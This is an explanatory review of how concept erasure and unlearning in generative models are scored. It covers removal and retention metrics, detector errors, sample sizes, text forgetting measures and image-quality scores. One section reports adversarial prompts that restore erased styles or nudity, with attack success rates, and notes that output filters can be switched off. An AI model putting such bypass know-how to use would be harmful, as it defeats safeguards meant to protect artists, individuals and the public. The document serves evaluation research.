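# Scoring concept erasure and unlearning in generative models: removal, retention and how the two are combined

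## What is removed, what is kept, and why both must be scored

Concept erasure and machine unlearning are techniques for changing a trained AI model so that it no longer produces something unwanted, such as a living artist's style, nudity or a private person's details, but keeps its other abilities. Researchers who work on image generators mostly use the first term, and those who work on language models the second. Anyone who proposes such a technique has to show that the unwanted material is gone and that the other abilities remain, and many papers then combine the two measurements into one number. Both measurements are needed because an unchanged model would pass a test of retention alone, and a ruined model would pass a test of removal alone.

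### The models and the task

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture out of random noise. At each of several dozen steps, a neural network estimates the noise in the current picture and removes some of it, until a clean image remains. Most erasure experiments use Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of these models, particularly version 1.4. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into an autoencoder that compresses and restores images, the denoising network, and a text encoder that turns the prompt into vectors. Those vectors reach the denoising network through its cross-attention layers, which link words in the prompt to regions of the picture. Many erasure methods edit only these layers.

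A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token at every step. Training raises the probability of the text in the training data, and the model memorizes some of that text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, mention social security numbers, passages from the Harry Potter novels, and knowledge that could help somebody build a biological weapon.

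The obvious remedy is to retrain the model without the offending data. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this, filtering explicit images out of the training set and spending 150,000 GPU-hours on the new model. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a nudity detector still found exposed body parts in 417 images from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Filtering the output takes far less compute. Stable Diffusion's included filter returns a black image whenever it detects an unsafe one, but *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone with the code and weights can switch such a filter off.

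The remaining option is to edit the weights of the finished model. *Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2023) aims to prevent unwanted content while preserving related concepts, without retraining from scratch. The concept to be removed is the *target concept*. A *retained concept* is anything the model should still be able to produce, and a *nearby concept* is a retained concept that resembles the target, such as tow trucks when the target is garbage trucks. The *unedited model* and the *edited model* are the model before and after the change.

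Erasing one concept can damage nearby ones because a network does not store each concept separately. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, describe the field's working assumption that concepts are distinct enough inside the network for an edit to change one and mostly leave the others alone. When Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, erased a group of celebrities that included Bill Clinton, Bill Murray was hard to keep because the two share a first name. The damage also grows with the number of concepts erased. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased artists from a list of 1,000 while protecting the rest of the list, and tracked the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, on ordinary captions. The score fell only slightly, from 31.32 to 30.08, with 100 artists erased, but dropped to 21.06 with 500 erased.

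### Erasing a concept and unlearning data

A concept can be nearly anything a prompt can describe. Xie and colleagues include objects, visual styles and abstract notions such as freedom, along with sensitive categories such as violence and nudity. Machine unlearning in its strict sense starts from something more definite, a list of training examples. The examples whose influence should be removed form the *forget set*, and the rest form the *retain set*. The edited model should behave like a *retrained reference model*, which is trained only on the retain set.

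For many image concepts, no such list exists. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues treat erasure as a separate problem for this reason, because a model may have learned the look of nudity, or of an artist's style, from a large and unknown part of its training data. Xie and colleagues also distinguish erasure, which targets meanings, from unlearning, which targets particular samples, usually to comply with privacy law.

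In *OpenUnlearning*, a software framework for comparing unlearning methods, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) separate fine-grained unlearning tasks for language models from open-ended ones. The TOFU benchmark is fine-grained. Its makers invented 200 fictional authors, trained a model on questions and answers about them, and set the task of forgetting some of them, so it is clear exactly which examples must be removed. WMDP, a benchmark on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, is open-ended because the model learned that knowledge from whatever sources its original developers used. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn that a forget set assembled for convenience can omit records that also taught the model the target.

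When the forget set is known, there is at least in principle a correct way for the edited model to behave, and evaluators can find it by training the reference model. When the target is a concept, evaluators have to decide what counts as its absence, and they usually leave that decision to a *detector*, a separate model that judges whether the concept is present in an output.

### How the methods work

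Among the methods for images, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, works by fine-tuning, that is, by further training of the finished model. A frozen copy of the unedited model predicts the noise in a half-finished picture twice, once with the target's name as the prompt and once with no prompt at all. The difference between the two predictions is what the concept contributes, and training pushes the edited model the opposite way. If ε(x, c) is the frozen copy's prediction for picture x with concept c, and ε(x) its prediction without a prompt, then the edited model learns to answer the prompt c with

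ε(x) − η [ε(x, c) − ε(x)],

where η sets the strength of the push. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits styles that a user has to ask for by name. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits nudity, which can turn up without any word for it in the prompt. The price of ESD-u is breadth: when its developers used it on Van Gogh, traces of his style also vanished from the work of other artists. The method has lasted. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still uses it as a baseline, now for flow-matching models.

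UCE (Unified Concept Editing), from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, requires no training. It takes a list of concepts to edit and a list to preserve, and finds new cross-attention weights with a single closed-form calculation that takes under a minute. These weights minimise the sum of two squared errors. One is the distance between the layer's new output for an edited concept and its old output for a harmless substitute, such as "art" in place of an artist's name. The other is the distance between the layer's new and old outputs for the preserved concepts.

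MACE, from Lu and colleagues, combines the two approaches to erase up to 100 concepts at once. It trains a small add-on module for each concept, then merges the modules with a closed-form calculation. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), this design needs separate training for every concept and relies on the denoising schedule of diffusion models, so it does not carry over to autoregressive image generators, which build an image piece by piece.

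For text, the oldest method is gradient ascent, which raises the model's prediction error on the forget set, where ordinary training would lower it. GradDiff does the same while continuing normal training on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues found that with gradient ascent alone, the model's performance on other tasks quickly drops to zero and its answers turn to gibberish. They attribute this to updates that stay about equally strong on examples the model has already forgotten. Their own method, NPO, adapts preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO treats the forget set as worse answers and uses no better ones. Its updates weaken once the edited model gives an answer a much lower probability than the unedited model did. SimNPO is a variant that uses a fixed margin instead of the comparison with the unedited model.

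RMU changes the model's internal representations rather than training on its answers. It pushes the network's activations on forget-set text towards a random vector and keeps its activations on other text unchanged. IdkNLL and IdkDPO train the model to say "I don't know" to questions about the target. IdkNLL does this by imitation, while IdkDPO teaches the model to prefer that reply to the original answer. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) similarly sorts twelve methods into divergence-driven optimization, representation misalignment and rejection.

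As Dorna and colleagues define them, all of the text methods except plain gradient ascent have one term in the training objective for forgetting and another for the retain set. UCE's two squared errors play the same roles. The experimenter chooses the relative weight of the two terms, so a single method can produce a range of edited models, from barely changed to badly damaged. Finding the best of them requires examining what they produce, because the training objective is not enough to identify it.

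### Two scores and four imaginary models

The *erasure score*, E, and the *retention score*, R, both run from 0 to 1. E is high when the target concept no longer appears, and R is high when the model produces retained concepts as well as it did before. In the simplest case, both scores come from one detector. The evaluator prompts the edited model for the target many times, and E is 1 minus the share of outputs in which the detector finds it. The evaluator also prompts for retained concepts, and R is the share of those outputs in which the detector finds the right one.

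Papers use different names for the two sides. Lu and colleagues call them efficacy and specificity, and add generality, meaning that synonyms of the target should also fail to produce it. *TOFU* (2024) uses "forget quality" and "model utility", though its forget quality measures closeness to the retrained reference model, which is not quite the same as E. *TOFU* plots models on these two axes. We can plot four imaginary models in the same way, with R on the horizontal axis and E on the vertical axis.

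| Imaginary model | E | R | Place on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unedited model | near 0 | near 1 | bottom right |
| A model that outputs only blanks | 1 | 0 | top left |
| A model that refuses only requests about the target | 1 | near 1 | top right |
| The ideal edited model | 1 | 1 | top right |

E alone does not distinguish the last three, one of which is useless, and R alone does not distinguish the unedited model from the ideal one. A good edit moves the model straight up from the bottom right, raising E without lowering R. Real edits usually also move it left, lowering R.

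A method that removes almost nothing can rank first on retention. Lu and colleagues erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with each of seven methods. The method from *Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models* had the highest retention, with 98.56% of retained objects still recognisable. But the erased objects were also recognisable in 98.34% of images, against 98.63% for the unedited model. Lu and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, so its inventors might have got better results from it.

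Ranking by E fails in the other direction. In a harder test on the same model, Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities, tried to keep 100 others, and used a face detector to score the results. Before editing, the detector recognised 96.48% of the faces to be erased and 93.88% of those to be kept, so E was about 0.04 and R about 0.94. The finished version of MACE had an E of 0.96 and an R of 0.85. An earlier variant, which merged the add-on modules by a plain weighted sum, reduced recognition of the erased faces to 0.08%, so its E was above 0.99, higher than the finished version's. But its R was 0.32, which means the detector failed to identify about two thirds of the people the edit was supposed to leave alone.

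Text models have an equivalent of blank output. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers every question with "I don't know", which in a certain sense forgets well but is useless. Such *degenerate outputs* at least show up on the chart if R is measured.

A model that refuses only requests about the target is a harder case, because it can score as well as the ideal model on both removal and retention. Stable Diffusion's black-image filter was a rough attempt at such a model. Xu and colleagues state that refusal does not establish removal, since the blocked material may still be recoverable. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Lu and colleagues accept that filters work when users can reach a model only through a company's interface, but object that they fail once users have the code. Their definition of successful erasure also requires the model to replace the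 target with a broader category or a generic scene, in an image that still looks natural. A black image does not meet this definition, even though a detector that checks only for the target would give it a perfect score.

### Who relies on the scores

Papers base central claims on scores that combine removal and retention. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), for example, selects the model with the largest product of forget quality and model utility for each method, then compares these models and reports state-of-the-art forget quality for its own method, K-FADE. Researchers also use combined scores earlier, when tuning methods. Dorna and colleagues gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials and selected among the results by the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score, which stays close to the lower of the two. A different average could have selected different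 models to represent the same methods.

People outside research also rely on these scores. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues argue that erasure makes a model's weights safe to distribute, but a developer who releases weights on that basis cannot recall them if the score turns out to have overstated how well the erasure worked. A company that relies on such a score to answer a deletion request faces a similar problem with the person who made it. Yet Dorna and colleagues, who compared eight methods on a language model with 1 billion parameters, found that the order of the methods changed greatly with the ranking scheme, and they left open which scheme is right.

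## Measuring whether the target concept is gone

To score erasure in an image model, an evaluator chooses prompts that should elicit the target concept, generates images from them with the edited model, runs a detector on each image, and counts the images in which the detector finds the target. Researchers make different choices at each step, so the same edited model can get very different scores. Text models need other measurements, because an answer can be partly right and because an evaluator can compute the probability of an answer the model did not write.

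### The count and its names

The simplest form of E goes by the name *unlearning accuracy* (UA) in the benchmark *UnlearnCanvas* (2024). The example in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) is Van Gogh's style, with a style classifier as the detector. For N images x₁ to x_N, a target concept c and a detector f,

UA = 1 − (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = c],

where the bracket equals 1 if the detector gives image xᵢ the label c, and 0 otherwise. If 10 of 200 images still get the label, UA is 0.95.

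A higher UA is better, but some papers use the same or a similar name for the opposite quantity. Kim and Qi define "erasure success rate" as the share of images in which the classifier still finds the target, so lower is better. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, use "erasing success rate" for the share in which the classifier does not find it. In *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026), UA stands for the classifier's accuracy on the target, so lower is better. Readers can tell which direction a table uses from the row for the unedited model, which should have about the worst figure in the erasure column.

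Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, instead measure the reduction relative to the unedited model. If N₀ images show the target before the edit and N after it, their *erasure proportion* is (N₀ − N)/N₀. The difference matters when the unedited model seldom shows the target. On I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, Bui and colleagues detected nudity in 16.7% of the pictures from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 13.84% after concept ablation. Unlearning accuracy is therefore 0.86 for the edited model, but it is already 0.83 for the unedited one, and the erasure proportion is only 0.17. The erasure proportion is negative if the target appears more often after the edit, as happened when Chen and colleagues used MACE with 20 training images to erase horror and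 counted 15% more horror pictures on I2P than before.

### The usual detectors

To detect objects, most researchers use ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. For styles, they often use a classifier with 129 labels, trained on paintings from WikiArt. Both rank all their labels by probability, so the evaluator has to decide how high the target must rank to count as present. Bui and colleagues erased five kinds of object at once with ESD and got a success rate of 95.5% when only the top label counted, but 88.9% when any of the top five did. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts an artist's style as present if it is among the classifier's top 10 labels. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, use the same classifier but count only the top label, so a picture for which "Van Gogh"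 ranks fifth would be a successful erasure under their rule and a failed one under the top-10 rule.

CLIP, the image-text model, needs no training for a particular target. An evaluator can compute the similarity between an image and the target's name and set a cut-off, or compare the image with two captions, such as "church" and "bird", and see which matches better.

NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1. The evaluator chooses the threshold above which a detection counts, and this varies across recent papers. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* uses 0.45, *GEM* (2026) uses 0.6, and *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7. Papers also differ in which body parts they count as nudity. The last of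 these counts four, while *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine, including feet, armpits and the belly. *SHIFT* (2026) reports the number of detections rather than the number of images, so one image can count several times.

Bui and colleagues published their I2P results at several thresholds. The figures are the percentage of images in which NudeNet still found nudity:

| Threshold | ESD | UCE | Concept ablation |
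|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.32 | 6.87 | 13.84 |
| 0.5 | 2.36 | 3.42 | 9.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 4.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 1.68 |

ESD does better than UCE at the two lower thresholds and worse at the two higher ones. The reversal means little, since the gap at 0.7 is about three images out of 4,703. But the gap at 0.3 is about 73 images, so a paper that reported only one of these thresholds could show either a clear win for ESD or a tie, depending on which it chose.

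For celebrities, the usual tool is the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, which can recognise about 2,300 faces. Xiang and colleagues count Taylor Swift as present only if she is the detector's top prediction. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), even before erasure, the model produced a recognisable likeness in an average of 62.8% of images across ten celebrities, from 52% for Lady Gaga to 74% for Taylor Swift. The average fell to 8.5% after ESD and 0.1% after UCE. The count of misses does not distinguish poor likenesses from good ones that the recogniser failed to identify.

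Where no classifier exists, researchers increasingly ask a vision-language model a yes-or-no question about each image. *GEM* used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check for characters such as Pikachu, and *Obliviate* (2026) combined three open models to check for the Coca-Cola brand. These judges are flexible, and Chen and colleagues preferred one after comparing several detectors with human labels. It found 95% of the images that people had labelled as horror, while CLIP found 48%. However, vision-language models can fail to distinguish between images. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on 672 pairs of images, asking it to score each image for safety. When the two scores differed, the model picked the safer image 94.7% of the time. Counting ties as errors lowers this to 41.8%, which implies that the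 model gave equal scores to more than half of the pairs.

### What detector errors do to the score

Two numbers describe a detector's errors. *Recall* is the share of images containing the concept that the detector flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged images that really contain it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, measured both on labelled images, including pictures that they generated with Stable Diffusion. Their results on the generated pictures, in percent, were:

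| Detector | Concept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | nudity | 99.6 | 56.9 |
| Q16, a classifier of harmful images | nudity | 88.4 | 5.8 |
| CLIP, two captions | nudity | 69.5 | 99.4 |
| CLIP, two captions | Van Gogh style | 94.4 | 78.8 |
| ResNet-50 | parachute | 99.9 | 70.2 |
| ResNet-50 | church | 100.0 | 75.8 |
| CLIP, two captions | church | 99.8 | 99.1 |

CLIP's near-perfect result for churches comes from an easy test, because the other caption was "bird". If an edited model drew a town hall instead of a church, CLIP would probably still match the image to "church".

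Low recall inflates E. Suppose an edited model still produces nudity in 80 of 200 images, so that the true E is 0.60. With a recall of 57% and no false alarms, NudeNet flags about 46 of them, and the measured E is 0.77. In general, if p is the true share of images showing the target, r the recall, and a the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flags, then

measured E = 1 − [p·r + (1 − p)·a].

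If r and a were the same for every method, the detector's misses would narrow the gaps between methods without changing their order. But r and a can differ, because each method distorts its images in its own way. Suppose method A leaves the target in 30% of its images and method B in 25%, and the detector's recall is 57% on A's images and 80% on B's. The measured scores are then 0.83 for A and 0.80 for B, although B erased more. An evaluator who knows r and a can solve the equation for p, but finding them requires people to label a sample of each edited model's output.

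There is evidence that detectors do worse on pictures from edited models. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark published at CVPR 2026, compared three candidate detectors by measuring the overlap between each detector's list of objects in a picture and a hand-labelled list, with 1 meaning identical lists. According to the supplement, ML-Decoder, the detector chosen for the benchmark, scored 0.97 on pictures from the unedited model but averaged 0.68 on pictures from three edited ones. CLIP fell from 0.97 to 0.51, and a captioning model from 1.00 to 0.37. The prompts may explain part of the fall, since the unedited model received only prompts that name the object, whereas the edited models also received indirect descriptions.

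False alarms lower E instead. Xiang and colleagues attacked their own edited model with 118 prompts designed to bring back nudity, and NudeNet, at a threshold of 0.45, counted 36 attacks as successful. A stricter check, which combined NudeNet with two questions to a vision-language model, found no recognisable nudity in any of them. The false alarms included armour, puppets, men's torsos and censor-like blur. The precision of 99.6% in the table was measured on ordinary generated pictures, which included few images like these. Xiang and colleagues deliberately tuned the stricter check to avoid false alarms, which biases it towards missing nudity. On 83 calibration images it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of 19 real cases. It also lowered the attack success rate for their own method from 30.5% to zero.

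### How many images are enough

E also has sampling error because it is estimated from a limited number of images. With N independent images, its standard error is √(E(1 − E)/N). Bui and colleagues generated 200 images per artist. With that many images and an E of 0.90, the standard error is 0.021, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.94. At an E of 0.50, the margin is about 0.07 either way. If two methods both score near 0.90 on separate sets of 200 images, a difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is at least about 0.06. Finding no detections in 200 images is still compatible with a true detection rate of up to 1.5%.

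Evaluators often generate several images from each prompt, and these tend to resemble each other, so the images are rarely independent. Adding prompts therefore reduces the margin of error more than adding images per prompt. *Obliviate* started from a brand benchmark with 56 Coca-Cola prompts, which at an E of 0.90 gives a margin of about 0.08, and added 500 prompts to narrow it. Repeating a test measures the variation directly. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* repeated its tests on difficult nudity prompts three times. On one prompt set, three existing methods averaged 90.6%, 90.7% and 91.1% success, with standard deviations between 2.2 and 4.4 points, so these results give no basis for ranking them.

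### Names, synonyms and descriptions

The easiest test, prompting for the target by name, no longer separates methods well. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* erased ten ImageNet objects, one at a time, from SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that generates an image in a single step, and used only the object's name as the prompt. Averaged across the ten objects, a ResNet-50 classifier recognised the target in 83.18% of the unedited model's images and in at most 0.40% of images after erasure with any of the methods.

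Prompts that are offensive but not visually specific are also a weak test, because even an unedited model often doesn't produce the target content from them. Chen and colleagues had three experts label thousands of images from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. Highly toxic prompts from the message board 4chan led to nudity, violence or horror in only 23% of images, compared with 76% for prompts built from explicit phrases in a fixed template. Before any erasure, the model would therefore have an E of 0.77 on the 4chan prompts and 0.24 on the template prompts.

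*EMMA* is a systematic attempt to vary the prompts. It covers 206 target concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 brand logos and 7 categories of unsafe content. For each target, Wei and colleagues use up to five kinds of prompt:

- the plain name, such as "cat";
- the name fused with another word, such as "cutecat";
- a synonym or nickname, such as "kitten", which they leave out for celebrities and styles;
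- a short description that never names the target;
- a longer version of that description.

ChatGPT wrote the synonyms and descriptions. One description of a dog mentions a loyal companion with a wagging tail, eager for a walk. To check that such prompts identify their targets, four native English speakers read 94 of them and chose the concept from five options. They were right for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones, but only 80% for art styles.

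Wei and colleagues generated 30 images per prompt and took the percentage in which a detector did not find the target. For objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the results were:

| Model | Name | Fused word | Synonym | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.7 | 23.9 | 40.9 | 29.3 | 23.2 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 91.0 | 82.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 86.8 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 73.8 |
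| MACE | 98.6 | 97.8 | 90.5 | 76.4 | 70.5 |

MACE leads UCE by 16 points when the prompt names the concept and trails it by 3 when the prompt is a long description. All three methods perform worse without the name, and Wei and colleagues conclude that current methods remove concepts only superficially. The results for objects support this. Given long descriptions, the unedited model draws the object 76.8% of the time and the MACE-edited model 29.5%, so the edit removed 62% of the object's appearances, compared with 98.5% when the prompt names the object.

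For other targets, the descriptive prompts hardly test erasure. Given a description of a celebrity, the unedited model fails to produce the right face in 96.0% of images for short descriptions and 92.5% for long ones. Edited models score 97 to 99 on these prompts, which is close to the unedited model's scores. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this for celebrities, but art styles have nearly the same problem: on long descriptions, the unedited model scores 89.1 and MACE scores 93.1. The unedited model has difficulty producing logos even when the prompt names them, and scores 57.3. An erasure score on any set of prompts should be reported with the unedited model's score on the same set.

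Whether an edited model should also fail to draw the erased concept when a prompt describes it without naming it depends partly on the purpose of the erasure. A prompt for a wagging tail and a playful walk describes a dog, but a model that can no longer draw tails or walks has lost more than dogs. If the concept is a company's logo or a person's likeness, however, the owner cares little which words produced the picture.

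### Attack success rate

Adversarial prompts are the hardest kind because they are selected or optimised to bring the target back. The usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of these prompts that succeed, and 1 − ASR can serve as an erasure score. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) notes that papers also measure ASR with direct requests and paraphrases, so the number means little unless the prompt set is named.

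Xiang and colleagues tested models with Van Gogh's style erased against seven attacks. After erasure with ESD, the style appeared for 2% of ordinary prompts, while the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 0% to 60% depending on the attack. AdvUnlearn, a method designed to withstand adversarial prompts, had an ASR of at most 2% under five of the attacks but 44% and 68% under the other two. An evaluator who used only the first five would have considered the style gone, so a low ASR is evidence only about the attacks tried. Most of the highest ASRs in this comparison come from an attack by the same research group, and that group's new method is the only one with an ASR of zero against that attack.

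The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the number of attempts. For three of the attacks, Xiang and colleagues count a case as a success if the target appears in either the ordinary output or the attack's output. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of ten succeeds about 40% of the time. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so a detector that is tolerable for single images can badly overstate the ASR when one detection among many images counts as a success.

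### Measuring forgetting in text

Evaluators of a language model usually have the exact answer the model should forget, so they can test the edited model against it directly. There are six common measures.

*ROUGE* measures how much the model's written answer overlaps with the reference answer. ROUGE-L recall is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the number of words in the reference.

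*Answer probability* is based on the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, not on the text it generates. Longer answers have lower probabilities, so evaluators correct for length. For a question q and an answer y of |y| tokens, the measure is P(y | q)^(1/|y|), the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

*Exact memorization* is the share of tokens in the reference answer that the model predicts correctly. For each token, the evaluator gives the model the question and the correct answer up to that point, then checks whether the model's most probable next token matches the reference.

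*Extraction strength* measures how little of the answer a model needs to be given before it completes the rest word for word. If k is the smallest number of opening tokens it needs and |y| is the answer's length in tokens, the score is 1 − k/|y|. A model that recites the answer from the question alone scores 1.

The *truth ratio*, from the TOFU benchmark, is the average length-corrected probability of several wrong answers divided by that of a paraphrase of the correct answer. A ratio well below 1 means that the model still gives the correct answer a higher length-corrected probability than the average wrong one.

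WMDP, the benchmark on hazardous knowledge, uses *multiple-choice accuracy*. Each question has four options, and the evaluator counts the most probable one under the model as the model's answer. The score is the share of questions the model gets right.

An invented example shows how far these measures can disagree. The question is "Where was the novelist Mira Holt born?", and the reference answer is "Mira Holt was born in Trieste", which we can treat as six tokens. One edited model answers "Mira Holt was born in Lisbon". Another answers "I don't know", but continues correctly as soon as the evaluator supplies the word "Mira". With made-up but plausible token probabilities, the scores are:

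| Measure | Unedited model | Answers "Lisbon" | Answers "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Answer probability | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Exact memorization | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Extraction strength | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Truth ratio | 0.55 | 1.63 | 0.53 |
| Multiple choice | right | wrong | right |

The "Lisbon" model has lost the only fact that matters, but its ROUGE score is 0.83 because five of the six words match. Its extraction strength is zero because it doesn't produce "Trieste" even when prompted with "Mira Holt was born in". The refusing model has a perfect forgetting result on ROUGE, but its extraction strength is still 0.83. Answer probability is nearly the same for both models because one very improbable token lowers the average by the same amount wherever it appears. Dorna and colleagues tested the reliability of the measures because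 of such disagreements.

For the first four measures, zero means complete erasure, and 1 minus the value gives an erasure score. On four-option multiple-choice questions, complete forgetting corresponds to an accuracy of about 25%, because a model that knows nothing about the subject still guesses right about a quarter of the time. A score far below that suggests remaining knowledge, since a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if something in it distinguishes that answer from the others. Someone who noticed this could do better than chance by ruling out the options the model chose. On 400 questions, pure guessing scores between about 21% and 29% in 95 of 100 tests, so 22% is not evidence of better forgetting than 26%, but 10% is too low to be explained by guessing. The floor can also be somewhat above 25% if general knowledge is enough to eliminate an implausible option.

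## Measuring what the model can still do

An erasure test checks for one concept, but retention covers everything else the model can draw or write, so an evaluator can test only a sample of it. In papers on image models, evaluators often generate pictures from thousands of ordinary captions and summarise them with FID, CLIP score or CMMD. They may also compute R directly by prompting for particular retained concepts. Both approaches can miss serious damage, and the second depends heavily on which concepts the evaluator picks.

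### FID

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of reference images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it for an older family of image generators. The evaluator first passes every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. As *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes, the last pooling layer turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers. For each set of images, the evaluator then computes the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and which of them vary together. With r for the reference set and g for the generated set,

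FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better, and two sets with the same averages and covariances score 0. If each image had only one number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

In erasure research, the reference images are usually photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, and the edited model generates its images from COCO captions. Lu and colleagues used 30,000 captions to test Stable Diffusion 1.4 after erasing nudity with MACE. The model's FID improved from 14.04 to 13.42, but its CLIP score worsened from 31.34 to 29.41. Of the seven erasure methods with both figures, MACE had the best FID and the worst CLIP score.

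An edited model can have a better FID than the original because FID measures distance from a set of photographs, and the original model's images are already some way from them. Suppose each image is reduced to one number, and the photographs have a mean of 0, the original model's images a mean of 3 and the edited model's images a mean of 2, all with the same spread. FID, which is then the squared difference in means, falls from 9 to 4, even though the edit may have changed every picture. FID also doesn't measure whether each picture matches its caption. If a model swapped the pictures it gave for cat and dog captions, FID would stay the same because the set of images would be the same.

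The features FID uses are another weakness. *BRICS* (2023) warns that FID can improve substantially without any gain in image quality, because distortions that happen to suit the ImageNet classes lower the distance. Lu and colleagues saw no consistent trend in FID or CLIP score after editing, and accept any value within a reasonable range. FID can detect a collapse, such as the 77.72 they measured when UCE erased 100 artists, but a difference of half a point is too small to rank methods on retention.

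### CLIP score

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption receive similar vectors. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, averaged over all generated images. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) multiplies the cosine by 2.5, while erasure papers usually multiply it by 100. On the second scale, a score of 31.34 is a cosine of about 0.31.

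The CLIP score would catch the swapped cats and dogs, because it compares each picture with its own caption. It can miss poor image quality, however, since a badly drawn picture can still match its caption. Its usable range is also narrow. When UCE erased 100 artists, the FID rose to 77.72, but the CLIP score was still 19.17. Erasing nudity with MACE lowered the CLIP score by 1.93 points from the unedited model's 31.34, which is about a sixth of the drop to the badly damaged UCE model's score. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) reports that ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, agrees better with human rankings than either CLIP score or FID, and gives images a wider range of scores.

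### CMMD

CMMD (CLIP Maximum Mean Discrepancy) compares two sets of images, as FID does, but takes its features from CLIP and uses a different distance. The evaluator measures the similarity of two feature vectors a and b with

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones, with σ setting how quickly it falls. Then

CMMD = average k within the reference set + average k within the generated set − 2 × average k between the sets.

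If both sets come from the same source, images are on average as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to 0. FID uses only averages and covariances, so it cannot distinguish sets that differ only in other ways. According to *M3-Score* (2026), CMMD assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution and needs fewer images. It also behaved consistently in tests where FID scores contradicted human ratings or did not reflect gradual improvements in quality.

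*Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the reference set with images that the unedited model made from the same prompts, so an edited model can no longer score better by producing images closer to photographs. After nudity erasure, the CMMD on COCO captions was 1.43 for the paper's own method, 4.05 for UCE, 13.94 for ESD and 139.47 for STEREO, which was designed to resist adversarial prompts. But CMMD counts harmless changes as damage. A model that began to draw every scene at dusk would score worse, even if each picture still fitted its caption. Like FID, CMMD also ignores which picture belongs to which prompt.

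### General captions and concepts of the same kind

COCO captions describe things like kitchens, traffic and people playing sport. Few are closely related to a typical erasure target, so testing on them reveals little beyond broad damage. Chatthee and colleagues observe that existing methods can preserve such general content but still damage concepts of the same kind as the target, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama. They therefore test celebrity and style erasure on both 5,000 COCO captions and 50 other celebrities or styles. For nudity and for characters such as Mickey Mouse, they use only the captions because there is no standard set of comparable concepts to preserve.

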